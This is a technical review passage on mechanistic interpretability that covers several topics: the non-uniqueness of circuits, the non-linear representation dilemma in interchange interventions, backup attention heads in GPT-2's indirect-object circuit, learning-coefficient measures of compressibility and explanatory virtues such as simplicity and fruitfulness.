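We can show that a large network has several circuits even though nobody can list them all. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers have even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits are also not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

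*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument relies on the number of possible circuits growing much faster than the number of distinguishable outputs. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges out of 100, but an output of three 8-bit numbers has only 16.8 million possible values, so about a million circuits share each value on average. Specifying any of these circuits takes the same 44 bits.

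*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Having several circuits matters because they may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different, equally defensible methods of analysis produced circuits that functioned differently.

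Networks with identical behaviour can also differ in the size of their mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks (which read their input one step at a time) trained to track the parity of a sequence. All 30 always gave the correct answer. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the parity had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A two-unit explanation would therefore be correct for some of these networks and wrong for others.

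Comparing networks' internal activations can still distinguish some algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Four algorithms sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their activations averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. This comparison can show that two networks work differently, but not what each one does.

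### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interchange interventions need a map that says where a network stores each variable. A variable could be a single neuron or a direction in activation space, or the network could encode it in a more complicated, nonlinear way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The map can achieve this as follows:

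1. The activations in each layer still determine the input exactly, so the map can recover the input and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it.
2. The map puts that variable in a coordinate of its own.
3. A researcher replaces this coordinate with its value on a different input.
4. The map runs in reverse and produces activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Such activations exist because, by assumption, every answer is reachable from every layer.

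The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, so the match reveals almost nothing about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

They also trained such maps. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, they could find the result of each pair's comparison in the early layers, but accuracy was much lower in the third. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers, and their accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

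The other task was indirect-object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

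### Would charging bits for the map help?

One possible repair is to include the map in the description and minimise L(algorithm) + L(map) at a given accuracy. This would make a large difference for the network that compares vectors. A linear map that rotates its 16 activations has 120 free numbers, or 960 bits at 8 bits each. The nonlinear map is a reversible network with ten layers. If each layer has the usual design, with two small networks that each have 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, the map has about 5,100 weights and takes 41,000 bits. The network it is meant to explain has only about 800 weights, or 6,400 bits.

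Counting the map's bits also penalises memorisation if the test uses enough data. Memorising a yes-or-no variable takes one bit per sentence, while specifying a direction among 1,024 activations at 8 bits per number takes 8,192 bits however many sentences there are. Memorising therefore takes fewer bits than specifying a direction in a test with 1,000 sentences, but more in one with 10,000. Sutter and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had learned the training names rather than a general mechanism.

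Their results during training also suggest that the map's length is informative. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. A measure that includes the map's length would thus give a shorter explanation for the trained model than for the untrained one.

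This does not fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer map. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's description length, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

A code that makes linear maps short assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network uses a curved representation, the correct map may take more bits than an incorrect linear one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations because the success of linear maps tracked the 410-million-parameter model's own performance more closely than that of nonlinear maps. But they could not justify this preference formally. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests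 that they may also learn part of the task.

### Backup parts

A circuit can correctly describe how a network normally works and still omit parts that matter when something fails. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect-object identification. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes backup name movers, which take over when the main three are ablated.

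Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that GPT-2 normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Backups are easy to miss. For example, suppose a main part outputs a positive number x, and a backup outputs ReLU(x − m), where m is the main part's output. While the main part works, m = x and the backup outputs 0. If the main part fails and outputs 0, the backup outputs x. Ablating the backup in the intact network therefore has no effect, just like ablating a part that always outputs 0.

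Minimising length makes an explanation more likely to omit the backup heads. Naming the three main heads among GPT-2's 144 takes 18.9 bits, and adding the eight backups takes another 41.5. If the tolerance covers only the intact network, including the backups may barely improve accuracy. If it also covers the network with the main heads removed, the backups become necessary. A circuit without them predicts that the model can no longer identify the name after this removal, but the model's actual margin falls by only 11%. The two tolerances lead to different shortest explanations, and each can be accurate under the conditions its tolerance covers.

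Wang and colleagues addressed this by requiring a circuit to be complete as well as faithful and minimal. A circuit is complete if it responds much as the full model does when researchers remove the same parts from both. Their circuit did better than a naive one but failed the hardest of these tests.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Adding the highest-ranked heads to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also improved circuits in eight other models more than adding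 random heads did, but researchers must already know the main parts to use it. VPD's adversarial ablation doesn't solve this problem either, because it never fully removes the parts it classes as important.

The type of intervention matters too. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, as in an OR gate. Corrupting either one alone in a normal run changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, which shows that each is sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that circuits identified by corruption alone were less complete and varied more between random seeds.

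Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both, its activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Together, the results showed that each hemisphere could maintain the plan and help restore the other.

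### Are the networks themselves compressible?

If a trained network contains less information than its number of weights suggests, we have more reason to expect that it has a short description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

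The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weight settings that increase a network's loss by at most ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. A smaller λ leaves a larger volume, so the weights need less precision. Specifying one of these settings takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits. The table gives examples with two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose best values are zero.

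| Increase in loss | Settings within ε | λ | Bits for ε = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disc with area proportional to ε | 1 | 10 |
| w₁² | strip with width proportional to ε^½ | ½ | 5 |
| w₁⁴ | strip with width proportional to ε^¼ | ¼ | 2.5 |

In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in neural networks, where many changes to the weights barely affect the output. Urdshals and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the true source of the data, some two-part code for n data points exceeds the ideal length by about λ × log₂ n bits. For a million data points and 1,000 parameters, the excess is about 10,000 bits if λ is 500, half the number of parameters, and about 2,000 bits if λ is 100.

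They compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at different stages of training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the prediction loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Within each model's training run, the relation was nearly linear over a wide range, and λ accounted for at least 98% of the variation once they excluded some stages. Other limits on the rise in loss gave similar results. When they compressed the weight matrices by factoring them into smaller ones, the relation was less regular, and it levelled off late in training for the largest model.

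The close fit supports the theory less than it may seem to. The formula relates λ to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values a weight can take, but the straight lines use the number of values itself. In most of the models, λ also rises steadily during training, so it would correlate with anything else that rises steadily. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates depend on their settings and may differ from the true λ, which nobody knows for large transformers.

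The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights need to be specified. Even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't identify the steps of the computation or distinguish between two explanations of the same weights. Rounding 6.9 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 shortens their description by three quarters, but the remaining 27.6 billion bits still don't explain what the weights do.

Compressibility would be more direct evidence that an explanation is true if training favoured mechanisms that are short in the researcher's code. For example, if training produced a mechanism of length L bits with probability 2^−L, a mechanism that was 10 bits shorter would be about 1,000 times as likely before any tests. Urdshals and colleagues' code does give shorter lengths to solutions that occupy more of the space of weights, which a random setting of the weights is more likely to land on. But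 training does not choose weights at random, and the Pythia experiments did not test codes that count features, subcomponents or edges.

### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. This is a stronger claim than Grünwald makes for short hypotheses. They draw the virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation, and regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations.

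Before comparing virtues, they require an explanation of a network to be valid. It must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. The 13-bit summary "add modulo 113" is invalid because it gives no causal steps. A complete record of the network's calculations on each input is valid and perfectly accurate, but simplicity is a reason to reject it, because it is so long that it explains very little.

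Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that wasn't available when it was proposed. In the indirect-object experiments, the map that failed on new names was not fruitful. A circuit that omits the backup heads would also not be fruitful if the new data came from ablating the main heads.

An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. More precisely, it has to be at a local maximum of

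log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is the description length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part code length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can improve under MDL. But an explanation can meet this condition without describing the mechanism. Changing 113 to 112 in "add modulo 113" makes about half of the answers wrong, so the summary is hard to vary even though the network works with angles.

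The framework also favours explanations that account for several observations together. Its measure of this, co-explanation, is

log [P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].

Suppose an explanation gives each of two neurons a 50% chance of being active, but predicts that they are always active together. When both are active, the joint probability is ½ and the product of the individual probabilities is ¼, so the co-explanation is 1 bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does poorly on co-explanation, since researchers usually explain one task at a time and give no preference to circuits that share parts. They also criticize it for rarely appealing to general laws about networks. They consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take many of the explanatory virtues into account.

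The virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework sets no fixed weights for them, so researchers can weigh them according to their goals. Someone who wants to edit a network may accept a longer explanation that includes the backups, while someone who only needs to predict its normal outputs may not. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic entities but make identical predictions.
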